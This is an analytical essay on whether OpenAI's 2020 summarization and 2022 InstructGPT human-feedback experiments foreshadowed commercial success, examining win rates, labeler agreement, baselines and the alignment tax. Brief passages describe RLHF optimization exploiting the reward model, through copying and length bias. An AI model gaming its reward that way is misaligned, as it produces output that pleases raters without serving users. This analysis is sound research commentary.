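# Small-scale human-feedback results as leading indicators of commercial value

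## The experiments, the terms and the questions a forecaster must answer

Human-feedback training methods adjust a language model (a program that produces text) using people's examples, ratings or comparisons. Between 2020 and 2022 OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, published experiments in which people preferred the output of fairly small models with such training to that of much larger models without it. The 2020 experiments covered only summarizing forum posts, while those of 2022 covered the wide range of requests that customers typed into OpenAI's text service. Such training has since become a standard part of commercial chatbots.

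Hindsight is a poor guide to whether the early results were the first sign of a very large business, as they now appear to be, because hardly anyone counts the promising laboratory results that led to little. It is harder to say whether a careful reader could have drawn that conclusion when the results came out, and with how much confidence. The answer depends on how the training works and on what people outside the company could have known at the time.

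### Why a base model does not follow instructions

A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text, mostly from the internet. The InstructGPT experiments of 2022 started from GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI introduced in 2020 in sizes up to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, which let other companies' software send text to the model and get text back. At the launch in June 2020, OpenAI (2020) explained that the API would return a completion, "attempting to match the pattern you gave it".

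GPT-3 could treat a request as a pattern to continue instead of an instruction to follow. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT, shows GPT-3's response to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with more requests, to explain gravity to a six-year-old, then relativity, the big bang and evolution. A web page with one such line may well be a list of exercises, so another exercise is a sensible continuation. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave the same diagnosis in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". InstructGPT responded to the same request by saying that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back. *Training language models to follow instructions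 with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the research paper behind the post, makes the general point that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions, so a larger model does not necessarily follow instructions better.

A skilled user could get around the problem by writing a prompt whose most likely continuation was the answer they wanted, such as two questions with good answers followed by a third question without one. GPT-3 could therefore do many things that it didn't do when simply asked. OpenAI suggested that human-feedback training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to elicit through prompts. If so, the training's commercial value should vary by customer, with novices gaining a lot and developers who already have a working prompt gaining little.

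### Demonstrations, a reward model and reinforcement learning

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three steps. They took the method from earlier work on narrower tasks, especially *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues.

OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors, or *labelers*, to write good answers, called demonstrations, for a training set of about 13,000 prompts. Some of the prompts came from API users. The labelers wrote others, because users had seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions and the project needed some to start. The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on these prompts and answers, a step called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). The objective is still to predict the next token, but in the new training text an answer follows each instruction.

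Labelers next compared outputs. For a set of about 33,000 prompts they ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so a single task yields many comparisons. On these the researchers trained a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, the reward. They fitted it so that the difference between two rewards fixes the probability that a labeler prefers one output to the other:

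P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^-(rA - rB))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of outputs A and B. If the rewards are equal, each output has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%; a difference of 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. During training, each comparison adds a loss of -ln P, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to the labeler's choice. If the preferred output's reward is higher by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it is lower by 1, the loss is 1.31, and training shifts the rewards to reduce it.

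Solving the formula for the reward difference gives the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P/(1 - P)). A *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's output to another's, and a win rate of 73% corresponds to a reward difference of about 1. Every later conversion of a win rate into a reward difference uses this formula.

Converting win rates to reward differences needs some care. The unit of reward reflects how reliably labelers choose one output over another, and has no connection with usefulness or money. If A is only slightly better than B but every labeler notices, A's win rate approaches 100% and the reward difference becomes very large. A win rate over a whole test set is also an average over different prompts. Suppose one model wins every time on half the prompts and half the time on the rest. Its win rate is 75%, which converts to a reward difference of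 1.1, although the difference on any single prompt is either zero or enormous.

In the last step nobody judges anything. The fine-tuned model receives a customer's prompt, from a set of about 31,000, and produces an output. The reward model scores the output, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Without a brake it goes wrong. The reward model only approximates labelers' judgement, and it does so best on outputs like those in its own training data, so hard enough optimization will turn up outputs that score well and that people dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which gives the quantity

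reward - β × ln(probability of the output under the new model / its probability under the starting model)

where β is a number that the researchers choose. An output that has become ten times as probable as it was under the starting model costs 2.3β. In the version to which they gave the name InstructGPT, the researchers also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, to limit the *alignment tax*, the performance that a model loses on other tasks when it learns to behave as people want.

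A model that has learned only from demonstrations has thus had human-feedback training but no RLHF. This distinction matters for nearly every instruction-following model that OpenAI sold before the end of November 2022.

### What happened when, and who knew

| Date | Event | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2020 | The summarization paper appears | RLHF on one task |
| January 2021 | OpenAI puts its first instruction-following models on the API, in beta | Demonstrations only |
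| 27 January 2022 | InstructGPT becomes the API's default; OpenAI posts the paper on its own site | RLHF in the paper, a different method on the API |
| March 2022 | The InstructGPT paper appears on arXiv, the public archive of research papers | As in January |
| 28 November 2022 | OpenAI releases text-davinci-003 | RLHF |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | RLHF, on a newer base model |

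The third column needs some explanation. The early beta models had learned from demonstration data alone, as Ouyang and colleagues mentioned in a footnote. A year later, when InstructGPT became the default, OpenAI said in a footnote that the models on the API used the same human data but a "similar but slightly different training method", which it promised to describe in a later publication. The difference became widely known only when OpenAI released text-davinci-003. Scale AI, which had supplied some of OpenAI's labelers, described the new model as a true RLHF model in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*. Its predecessor, text-davinci-002, had been trained by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and highly rated model outputs.

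Leike, quoted in The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* (2022), said the new model scored higher on human preference ratings "without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022) reported that ChatGPT followed within days. In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. But ChatGPT started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022, so comparing ChatGPT with the original GPT-3 cannot isolate the effect of human feedback.

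Outsiders had meanwhile wrongly attributed odd behaviour in text-davinci-002 to RLHF. A contributor to the web forum LessWrong did so in the title of a post and in months of conversations with dozens of people, none of whom objected. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected the error late in 2022. OpenAI's footnote had been on its website since January, but the contributor found it only on the day of writing the correction.

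This is why each fact in a forecast needs an *information date*, the day as of which the forecast is made. Only evidence public by that day counts, unless the forecaster is an insider. An outsider in the summer of 2022 who took the commercial use of text-davinci-002 as evidence for RLHF would have been wrong, though the footnote was a reason for doubt. An OpenAI employee could have avoided the mistake at the time, and could also have seen how customers used the beta models throughout 2021. The rule also affects smaller matters, such as when to date the InstructGPT result. Its arXiv date is more than a month too late, because the paper was already on OpenAI's site on 27 January 2022, as Axios reported that day.

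### Three forecasts

A *leading indicator* is an early measurement that changes the probability of a later outcome. The size of the change depends on how often the measurement appears when the outcome follows, compared with how often it appears when the outcome does not. In a hypothetical case, a forecaster gives a new training method a 20% chance of winning over customers, and labelers then prefer its outputs by a wide margin. If such a margin appears for 80% of methods that later win over customers and 40% of those that don't, the odds double from 1:4 to 1:2, and the probability rises to 33%. If the margin is equally common in both groups, the result has no value as an indicator.

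The later outcome also needs a definition, because the claim that the early experiments predicted ChatGPT usually combines three separate forecasts: that human-feedback training would improve the largest models' outputs on broad tasks, that customers would switch to the improved models, and that revenue would grow many times over.

The right evidence for the forecast about outputs is a set of comparisons on varied prompts, with models of several sizes. The 2020 paper covered only one task, summarization. Ouyang and colleagues later sorted the API prompts in their comparison data by use and found that 4.2% were for summarization and 45.6% for open-ended generation. Those prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers try out models, so the figures leave out traffic from finished products. A forecaster in September 2020 could see that the paper was limited to one task but could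 not have used these percentages, because OpenAI did not publish them until January 2022.

Customers decide whether to switch models, and their judgments may differ from those of labelers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a labeler who sees only the prompt might misread what its writer wanted. Customers also weigh things labelers don't see, such as price, speed and the trouble of rewriting prompts that already work. OpenAI also noted that if alignment techniques make models worse at tasks people care about, fewer people will adopt them. The best evidence would be the share of traffic that moved to the new models while the old ones remained on sale at a similar price. Total usage is much weaker evidence. InstructGPT became the default on 27 January 2022, so new developers could end up using it without choosing it. Ten weeks earlier, OpenAI (2021) had removed the API's waiting list,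 in a post that also listed the instruction-following models among the past year's improvements. A rise in use in early 2022 would therefore have had at least two explanations besides a preference for the new models.

Revenue depends on how many people pay and how much, and a labeler's comparison measures neither. OpenAI did report early signs of demand. In September 2020 it said that the API had received tens of thousands of applications, which seems to mean requests for access (OpenAI, 2020). Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported more than 300 applications, this time meaning software products, and an average output of 4.5 billion words a day. These figures measure interest and use, not income. They also come from a time when the instruction-following models were still in beta or did not yet exist, so they are better evidence of demand for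 language models than of demand for human feedback. Use does not always produce income either. ChatGPT was free at its launch, so its first users brought in no subscription revenue. Revenue can also multiply for other reasons, such as better base models or a more convenient interface, in which case a correct forecast would not show that the experiment was a good indicator.

An example, again with invented figures, shows why it matters to keep the forecasts separate. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 90% to better outputs, 60% to customers switching if outputs improve, and 20% to a many-fold rise in revenue if both happen. The probability of all three is then about 11%. A new laboratory result that raises the first figure from 90% to 99% raises the combined probability only to about 12%. To raise it further, the result would also have to change the forecast for switching or spending,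 for instance by showing a gain so large that customers could hardly ignore it.

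## Establishing what was measured: the 2020 summarization result

The 2020 paper directly addresses only one of the three forecasts, the one about better outputs, and its evidence is almost entirely labelers' preferences. OpenAI had found a year earlier that such preferences can be a poor measure of quality.

### A high win rate for copied text

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied RLHF to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. To teach it summarization, they showed labelers a Reddit post or a news article with four candidate summaries and asked which was best. The main models learned from 60,000 such choices. Labelers then preferred the trained model's summary to a human-written one for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles.

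The researchers found these figures worrying. Their model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Taking the first three sentences of a post, which requires no model, did slightly better, and labelers preferred the result to the human-written summary for 97% of posts. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers disagreed with the labelers and said they thought the human-written summaries captured the overall message better. They had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and a labeler in a hurry can spot copied text much faster than they can judge a paraphrase. Copying did help with accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 of the model's Reddit summaries, they found 26 accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained by supervised fine-tuning.

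Agreement rates would have given the problem away. On Reddit summaries, an author and a labeler picked the same candidate out of four 38% of the time, where random choice gives 25%. Two authors agreed 61% of the time. (The 38% comes from the paper's appendix. The main text has 46%, which in the appendix is the rate between two labelers.)

Ziegler and colleagues' model beat human-written summaries 96% of the time, compared with 61% to 70% for its 2020 successors, so a forecaster who ranked experiments by win rate would have put the earlier model well ahead. The gap is partly due to Ziegler and colleagues taking a majority vote of three labelers, which pushes win rates away from 50%. But even if every post were alike and the labelers voted independently, a 96% majority rate would mean that a single labeler still chose the model's summary about 88% of the time.

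### Getting labelers to judge as researchers did

In 2019, OpenAI received labelers' choices within about half an hour and used them while training was still running, so it often discovered bad labeling only after training ended. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, it collected comparisons in large batches instead. It also hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, according to its post on the result, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. Because their pay didn't depend on how many summaries they judged, they had much less incentive to rush.

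New labelers practised on a shared set of examples, and the researchers sometimes told them immediately which summary they had chosen and why. The team kept labelers who passed a threshold for speed and agreement, and later dismissed the weakest. Before comparing two summaries, labelers had to write down what each seemed to mean without having seen the post, because ambiguities are easy to miss after reading it.

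Labelers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, give or take 2 points, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, give or take 4. These were choices between two summaries, so chance alone gives 50% and the figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019. A rough correction is to ask how far each rate lies between chance and perfect agreement:

| | Labeler with researcher | Researcher with researcher |
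|---|---|---|
| 2019, best of four | 17% of the way | 48% of the way |
| 2020, better of two | 54% of the way | 46% of the way |

By this measure, labelers went from about a third of the researchers' own consistency to roughly all of it. The 77% figure slightly overstates agreement because it covers only comparisons between summaries from one of the supervised models, where the researchers had done the most labeling themselves. On the comparisons behind the paper's main result, labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time.

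High agreement between labelers and researchers shows that the labelers applied the researchers' idea of a good summary, but not that readers share that idea. OpenAI had selected and trained its labelers to agree with its researchers, and its labelers also judged the finished models. Ziegler and colleagues had called this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it can show that a model matches its labelers' preferences without showing that the labelers judge what matters.

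### From 61% and 43% to a head-to-head rate

Reddit users often add a short summary to a long post under the heading TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), which gave the team a large supply of human-written reference summaries. After filtering, the dataset held 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, or very roughly 18 to 36 words. About two-thirds of the posts concerned relationships. Labelers made 64,832 comparisons between summaries, which the researchers used to train models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters with RLHF. As baselines, they trained models of up to 13 billion parameters by supervised fine-tuning on the Reddit users' summaries.

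In the main test, labelers compared a model's summary of a post with the reference summary. They preferred the 1.3B human-feedback model's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. They preferred the 6.7B human-feedback model's summaries 70% of the time.

These percentages compare each model with Reddit users, not with the other model. The preference formula gives an estimate of how the two models would do against each other. Convert each win rate into a reward difference, subtract, and convert back:

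ln(0.61/0.39) - ln(0.43/0.57) = 0.45 + 0.28 = 0.73

1/(1 + e^-0.73) = 0.67

So labelers should prefer the small human-feedback model's summary to the large supervised model's about 67% of the time, or two times in three.

The calculation assumes that the reward gap between the models is the same on every post and can be inferred from the average win rates, but either assumption could be false. Suppose that on 18% of posts, the human-feedback model always beats both the reference and the supervised model, and the supervised model always loses to the reference. Suppose also that the two models are equally good on the remaining posts. Their win rates against the references could still be 61% and 43%, but the human-feedback model would beat the supervised model only 59% of the time. If instead the reward gap is the same on all posts, but a fifth of the reference summaries are so bad that either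 model always beats them, the head-to-head rate is 72%. The smaller model wins in both of these invented cases, and a forecaster should rely on that part of the estimate.

The reference summaries may well be bad. Reddit users write them quickly and for free. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper as *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), and one of its referees described such references as usually noisy. Beating them more than half the time therefore doesn't prove that a model writes better than a careful human. OpenAI thought its models had "likely not reached human-level performance".

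The supervised models were respectable baselines. A 6.7B supervised model trained on news scored slightly better than the best specialized systems of mid-2019 on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. However, the researchers accidentally trained the supervised Reddit models at lower numerical precision than the human-feedback models, as they acknowledged in a footnote. They estimated that the effect was equivalent to less than a 20% difference in model size, which is small compared with a factor of ten.

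### Length, copying and top marks

After 2019, the obvious suspicion is that the labelers had found a new shortcut, most likely judging summaries by length. They tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write up to the length limit.

To separate length from quality, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts which summary a labeler prefers from the models' identities and the log ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that log ratio to zero estimates the preference between summaries of equal length. With this adjustment, the 6.7B human-feedback model's win rate against the references fell from 70% to about 65%, and length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size. If the 1.3B human-feedback model's win rate against the references also falls by 5 points and the large supervised model's stays at 43%, the 1.3B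 model's implied win rate against the large supervised model falls from 67% to 63%.

Some of the length effect reflects quality, because a longer summary can include more of what matters. One of the paper's examples is a post by a young man nervous about a first date at the beach. The supervised model's summary mentions the date, the beach and a request for advice. The human-feedback model's summary adds that he is cycling there and feels nervous and excited, and it ends with "Thanks!" A reader may want the added details but doesn't need the "Thanks!" The reward model was also somewhat biased towards length. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7B reward model scored the improved version higher about 65% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

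The 2020 summarization models did not repeat the wholesale copying seen in 2019. The researchers measured the share of each summary's adjacent word pairs that appeared in the same order in the post. For the 6.7B models, the share was 46% with human feedback and 49% with supervised fine-tuning. The 1.3B human-feedback model copied slightly more than its supervised counterpart, 53% against 49%.

Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. The human-feedback models did better on all four, especially coverage. Labelers gave a 7 for overall quality to 45% of summaries from the 6.7B human-feedback model, compared with 20% of those from the 6.7B supervised model and 23% of the reference summaries.

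These ratings are more useful than the win rates for a commercial forecast, because a win rate doesn't show whether the summaries being compared were good or bad. If a business could publish only summaries with top marks and had to rewrite the rest, switching from the supervised model to the human-feedback model would cut its rewriting from 80% of summaries to 55%. But it would still need someone to read every summary, since nothing in the output marks the good ones.

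### A test on news articles

The team next gave its Reddit-trained models news articles, which are more than twice as long as the posts and written in a very different style. The models had met news in their original training on internet text, but none of the human-feedback training had involved it. Labelers rated the results from 1 to 7:

| Source of the news summary | Average length in characters | Average rating |
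|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, an 11B model fine-tuned on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| Human-written reference | 314 | 5.54 |
| 6.7B, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| 6.7B, human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B base model, given examples | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7B, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |

The bottom three rows are encouraging because some of what the model learned about summarizing evidently wasn't specific to Reddit. A model trained to imitate Reddit summaries was no better at summarizing news than the base model with a few examples in its prompt, but the model that learned from comparisons of Reddit summaries was rated 0.65 higher than that base model. It also came within 0.15 of a model of the same size trained on news, even though its summaries were little more than half as long.

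OpenAI also claimed that, after controlling for length, its model's news summaries rated higher than the human-written ones. This claim is weaker than the length-controlled result on Reddit. The human-feedback model's ratings rose by 0.87 for every 100 extra characters, and extending that slope to the length of the human-written references gives a rating of about 6.5. But the lengths of the model's summaries had a standard deviation of only 30 characters, and the references were 139 characters longer on average, so the estimate is for a length the model almost never produced.

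The top row matters more to anyone thinking about customers, because labelers gave their highest ratings to the opening of the article, which takes no model to produce. This time the researchers looked into the labelers' reasons and mostly agreed with them. The "references" in this dataset were highlights from news sites, written for people who had already seen the headline. Of 20 cases in which labelers had strongly preferred the opening sentences, 13 had a reference that left out a key point and 10 had one with information absent from the article. The team had chosen Reddit for its main experiment because such shortcuts do badly there. This was sensible for research, but it means the main result comes from a task where a good model could easily improve on simple methods, while a business with news to summarize had a free alternative that labelers liked better.

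### What the experiment left out

The supervised models learned from summaries written by Reddit users, whatever their quality, while the human-feedback models learned from tens of thousands of judgements by paid, carefully trained labelers. In a fair test, labelers would have spent a similar amount of time writing excellent summaries, and a model would have been fine-tuned on those. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this but said that such a baseline was prohibitively expensive, in a project that had already taken thousands of labeler hours.

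The omission limits what one can infer from the 61% and the 43%. A model that imitated Reddit users perfectly would beat them half the time, so 43% is about what one would expect of a competent but imperfect imitator. The human-feedback model passed 50% because it was trained toward something better than Reddit summaries. Training on demonstrations by the same labelers would have had that advantage too, and the paper doesn't show how much of the gap it would have closed. A forecaster could therefore credit the gain to human-feedback training in the broad sense, but had much less reason to credit it to reinforcement learning.

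The experiment also included no task besides summarization, no comparison with the full-size GPT-3, and no customers. OpenAI's first commercial product, its API, was by then less than three months old; Vanian (2020) reported its launch on 11 June in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*. Labelers judged how faithfully a summary conveyed a post to someone who could read only the summary. They did not need the summaries for anything, and the experiment did not measure what a summary would be worth to someone who did.

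### What the result supported in September 2020

The researchers thought the method could apply to "any task where humans can compare samples", and named dialogue, machine translation, question answering, speech synthesis and music generation. That list is too broad to read as a prediction of chatbots. Ziegler and colleagues had given a better argument for dialogue in 2019. They argued that the goal of a conversation is difficult to define without the person taking part in it, and that the longer a conversation lasts, the more likely a model trained on examples is to reach a situation they don't cover. Neither paper contains a sales forecast. The 2020 team explained its work chiefly as preparation for more powerful AI systems, whose mistakes would be harder to spot.

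OpenAI had publicly described a commercial use for human feedback when it launched its API in June 2020, telling developers that they could improve performance on a particular task by training on their own examples or "by learning from human feedback provided by users or labelers". When the summarization paper appeared that September, the natural commercial use to infer from it was therefore a tuning service, in which a customer with one well-defined task pays for comparisons and gets a small model that performs as well as a large one on that task. The paper had not tested the bigger step of building a general assistant that improves for everybody at once.

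Expert opinion was favourable, but it too was limited to summarization. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* found little technical novelty but strong results, "likely to set a new standard for the task of summarization". The conference published its reviews with the proceedings, too late for a forecast made in September, but a specialist could have reached the same view from the paper alone.

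A careful reader could have been confident that human feedback improved short summaries more than a tenfold increase in model size did, at least as judged by people OpenAI had trained. It was reasonable to expect gains on other tasks where a person can quickly tell a better answer from a worse one, but the evidence for that was thinner, because the main result would have looked much the same if the method worked only for summaries. Only the news test counts against that possibility, and it also involved summaries. The paper gave little reason to change a forecast of whether customers would switch models or spend more. The most useful next evidence would have been the same comparison against GPT-3 on requests that API customers were actually sending.

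## Checking the baselines: the 1.3B InstructGPT model against GPT-3

OpenAI published that comparison almost seventeen months later, on 27 January 2022. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The losing model was about 135 times the size of the winner, compared with ten times in the summarization experiment.

### What the headline compares

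The two models have the same architecture, but only the small one received human-feedback training. Labelers preferred its outputs despite its smaller size. This doesn't mean that a small model can match larger ones that had the same training, such as the 6B and 175B versions of InstructGPT that OpenAI also trained.

Some of the press missed this. AIwire (2022) reported that the latest version of InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters. Kahn (2022), in the Fortune newsletter *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, described InstructGPT as "a much smaller piece of software" with some 1.5 billion variables, the figure used for the smallest size in a chart in OpenAI's post. OpenAI had announced that InstructGPT models were now the default on its API, but not that the smallest one was. Anyone relying on these articles could have concluded that OpenAI was about to serve all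 its customers with a model less than 1% as large as before, which would have been a much better reason to forecast profits than anything in the paper.

Ouyang and colleagues compared the 1.3B InstructGPT model with GPT-3 by measuring how often each beat a third model, a 175B GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning only. They chose this baseline because it performed near the middle of the range. The 1.3B InstructGPT model beat it more often than GPT-3 did, which settles the order of the two models. The size of the gap is uncertain because they gave no head-to-head percentage.

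The test set held 3,196 prompts from roughly 1,800 customers, none of whom had contributed to the training data. Labelers rated each output from 1 to 7 and then ranked all the outputs for a prompt. Their instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness for most tasks, and suggested settling close calls by asking which output they would rather get from a customer assistant. That question is fairly close to a commercial one, although the labelers were answering it for people they had never met. They marked the writer's intention as unclear in 8% of the test prompts.

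### Prompts written for GPT-3 and labelers new to the project

Most of the prompts came from users of OpenAI's earlier instruction-following models, who wrote them as instructions. One of the paper's examples asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. A practised GPT-3 user would more likely have typed text for the model to continue, such as the heading "Baby name ideas for a boy:" followed by a numbered list that breaks off after two names. The researchers acknowledged that prompts written as instructions probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

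OpenAI also repeated the test on prompts that customers had submitted to GPT-3. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT by a similar margin, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before. This check matters more for a commercial forecast than the headline result, because OpenAI's existing customers in January 2022 included many people who wrote prompts of this kind. If labelers had preferred GPT-3 on these prompts, those customers would have had a good reason to stay with it.

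The result is weaker evidence about customers who had worked hard on their prompts. Some of the GPT-3 prompts shown in the paper are careful, with several solved cases before the unsolved one, but another, "Name some rare gems", is just an instruction. Because the prompts came from the Playground, the test would hardly represent a company that had spent weeks refining a single prompt for its product.

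The labelers were another possible source of bias. The people who judged the final models had also produced the demonstrations and rankings used to train them, so InstructGPT might have learned only the preferences of about 40 contractors. To test this, the researchers hired a separate group from the same vendors, without the screening test given to the original group. These held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. They also agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the original group.

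A further test supported the same conclusion. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The models predicted those labelers' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining group's choices 69.6% of the time. Since guessing gives 50%, the models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over chance with new labelers. They also predicted a new labeler's choices nearly as well as another labeler would have.

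Both results make it unlikely that the preference for InstructGPT was peculiar to particular labelers, but they don't rule out a bias that all the labelers shared. Both groups worked for the same researchers, who wrote the labeling instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. The researchers described the training labelers as mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and no customers judged outputs in the main comparison.

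### How far a good prompt closes the gap

The paper does give head-to-head results for the 175-billion-parameter models. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time (±3 points), or 71% (±4 points) when GPT-3 was given a well-chosen prompt.

Two of the researchers competed to write a prefix, a piece of text with worked examples, that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. Each spent an hour with the model and came up with their two best prefixes. The winning prefix was the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score on a separate set of prompts. In the comparison, the researchers put it before every customer's request.

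The preference formula turns the two win rates into reward differences:

ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73

ln(0.71/0.29) = 0.90

The prefix removed 0.83 of a gap of 1.73, or about half, though the share could be as low as 28% or as high as 64% if both win rates are off by their full margins of error in opposite directions. Even 28% is a lot for two hours' work, so a forecaster who quotes the 85% without the 71% is partly measuring how badly a base model handles requests in the wrong format.

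The 85% comparison applies to someone typing plain requests into GPT-3, while the 71% comparison is closer to the experience of a developer with a good general-purpose prompt. A developer with one well-defined task could have written a prompt with examples of that task and might have found an even smaller difference, but the researchers didn't test this. However, few customers could have their prompts written by the people who built the model, so the prefix may also have been better than what many developers wrote.

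### When win rates do not add up

The paper also makes it possible to test the conversion of win rates that the summarization result required. The researchers trained two rival models by fine-tuning the 175B GPT-3 on FLAN and on T0, two collections of public language-processing datasets with an instruction attached to each task. Each rival learned from about a million examples. All the models then faced the common opponent, the 175B model with supervised fine-tuning only. InstructGPT beat it 73.4% of the time and the FLAN-tuned model 29.8% of the time. From these two figures one can predict how InstructGPT should do against the FLAN-tuned model:

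ln(0.734/0.266) - ln(0.298/0.702) = 1.015 + 0.857 = 1.872

1/(1 + e^-1.872) = 0.87

Ouyang and colleagues also ran the comparison directly, and the T0-tuned model provides a second case:

| | FLAN-tuned GPT-3 | T0-tuned GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the common opponent | 29.8% | 26.8% |
| InstructGPT's predicted win rate against it | 87% | 88% |
| InstructGPT's measured win rate against it | 78% | 79% |

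The prediction is 9 points too high both times, which is more than sampling error can explain. Even if each FLAN figure is off by its full margin in the direction that narrows the gap, the prediction falls only to 84% and the measured rate rises only to 82%.

The likely cause is that the gap between two models varies from prompt to prompt, while the formula assumes it is constant. Suppose the FLAN-tuned model always loses to the common opponent on 40% of prompts, perhaps those that ask for stories, and is equally good on the rest. It would then win 30% of the time overall, close to the measured rate. If InstructGPT beats the common opponent 73.4% of the time on every kind of prompt, it beats the FLAN-tuned model 84% of the time. If InstructGPT has the same overall win rate but always wins on stories, it beats the FLAN-tuned model only 73% of the time, because most of its wins are on prompts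 where the FLAN-tuned model would lose anyway. The measured 78% lies between these two hypothetical results, and both are below the formula's 87%.

The conversion got the order right but overstated the gaps. In both cases the measured gap, expressed as a reward difference, was about two-thirds of the predicted one. The same reduction would lower the head-to-head estimate for the 2020 summarization models from 67% to 62%. Two cases from one experiment are not enough to establish a general correction, and the earlier invented figures showed that the conversion can also understate a gap. But a forecaster who has to chain win rates together should still expect a direct comparison to show a smaller gap.

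### A preferred model can be a weaker one

Labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT model to GPT-3, but GPT-3 was much more capable by most ordinary measures. The table gives scores on four academic tests, with no worked examples in the prompt. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible of four continuations of a short text. SQuADv2 has questions about a passage, some of which the passage doesn't answer. DROP's questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic. F1 and BLEU measure, out of 100, how much the model's words overlap with a correct answer or translation.

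| Test | 1.3B InstructGPT | 175B GPT-3 | 175B RLHF, no original text mixed in | 175B InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 55 | 78 | 74 | 81 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 45 | 64 | 44 | 60 |
| DROP (F1) | 15 | 28 | 13 | 15 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 26 | 39 | 24 | 34 |

GPT-3 beat the small InstructGPT model by 13 to 23 points on every test. A company that needed translations, or answers extracted from documents, would have made a poor choice by picking the model that labelers preferred.

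The last three columns show the alignment tax. RLHF alone lowered the 175B model's scores by 20 points on SQuADv2 and about 15 on translation. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into RLHF training recovered most of these losses, and the mixed version scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though its DROP score barely recovered. In tests on the 1.3B model, strengthening the penalty for drifting away from the starting model didn't restore the lost performance, even at 100 times the usual strength.

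Labelers hardly noticed any of this. The researchers found that mixing in the original text made no large difference to labelers' preferences, although it raised the 175B model's SQuADv2 score from 44 to 60. A win rate on customers' prompts is evidently a poor way to detect this kind of damage, so a forecaster needs the academic tests as well.

Part of the alignment tax may come from answer format. F1 compares the output with a short target such as "25 to 44", so a model that gives the right answer in a full sentence loses points. When the prompt included worked examples, which show the expected format, the 175B InstructGPT model scored 33 on DROP against GPT-3's 35, and both scored 70 on SQuADv2, so InstructGPT had kept most of the ability.

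Labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model 135 times its size, but human evaluators found it slightly worse on TruthfulQA than an untuned GPT-3 model of the same size. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Other InstructGPT models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. An automatic scoring method had also put the 1.3B model well ahead, with 29% truthful and informative answers against 19%, but the researchers credited two colleagues with pointing out that this method overstated the gains from RLHF.

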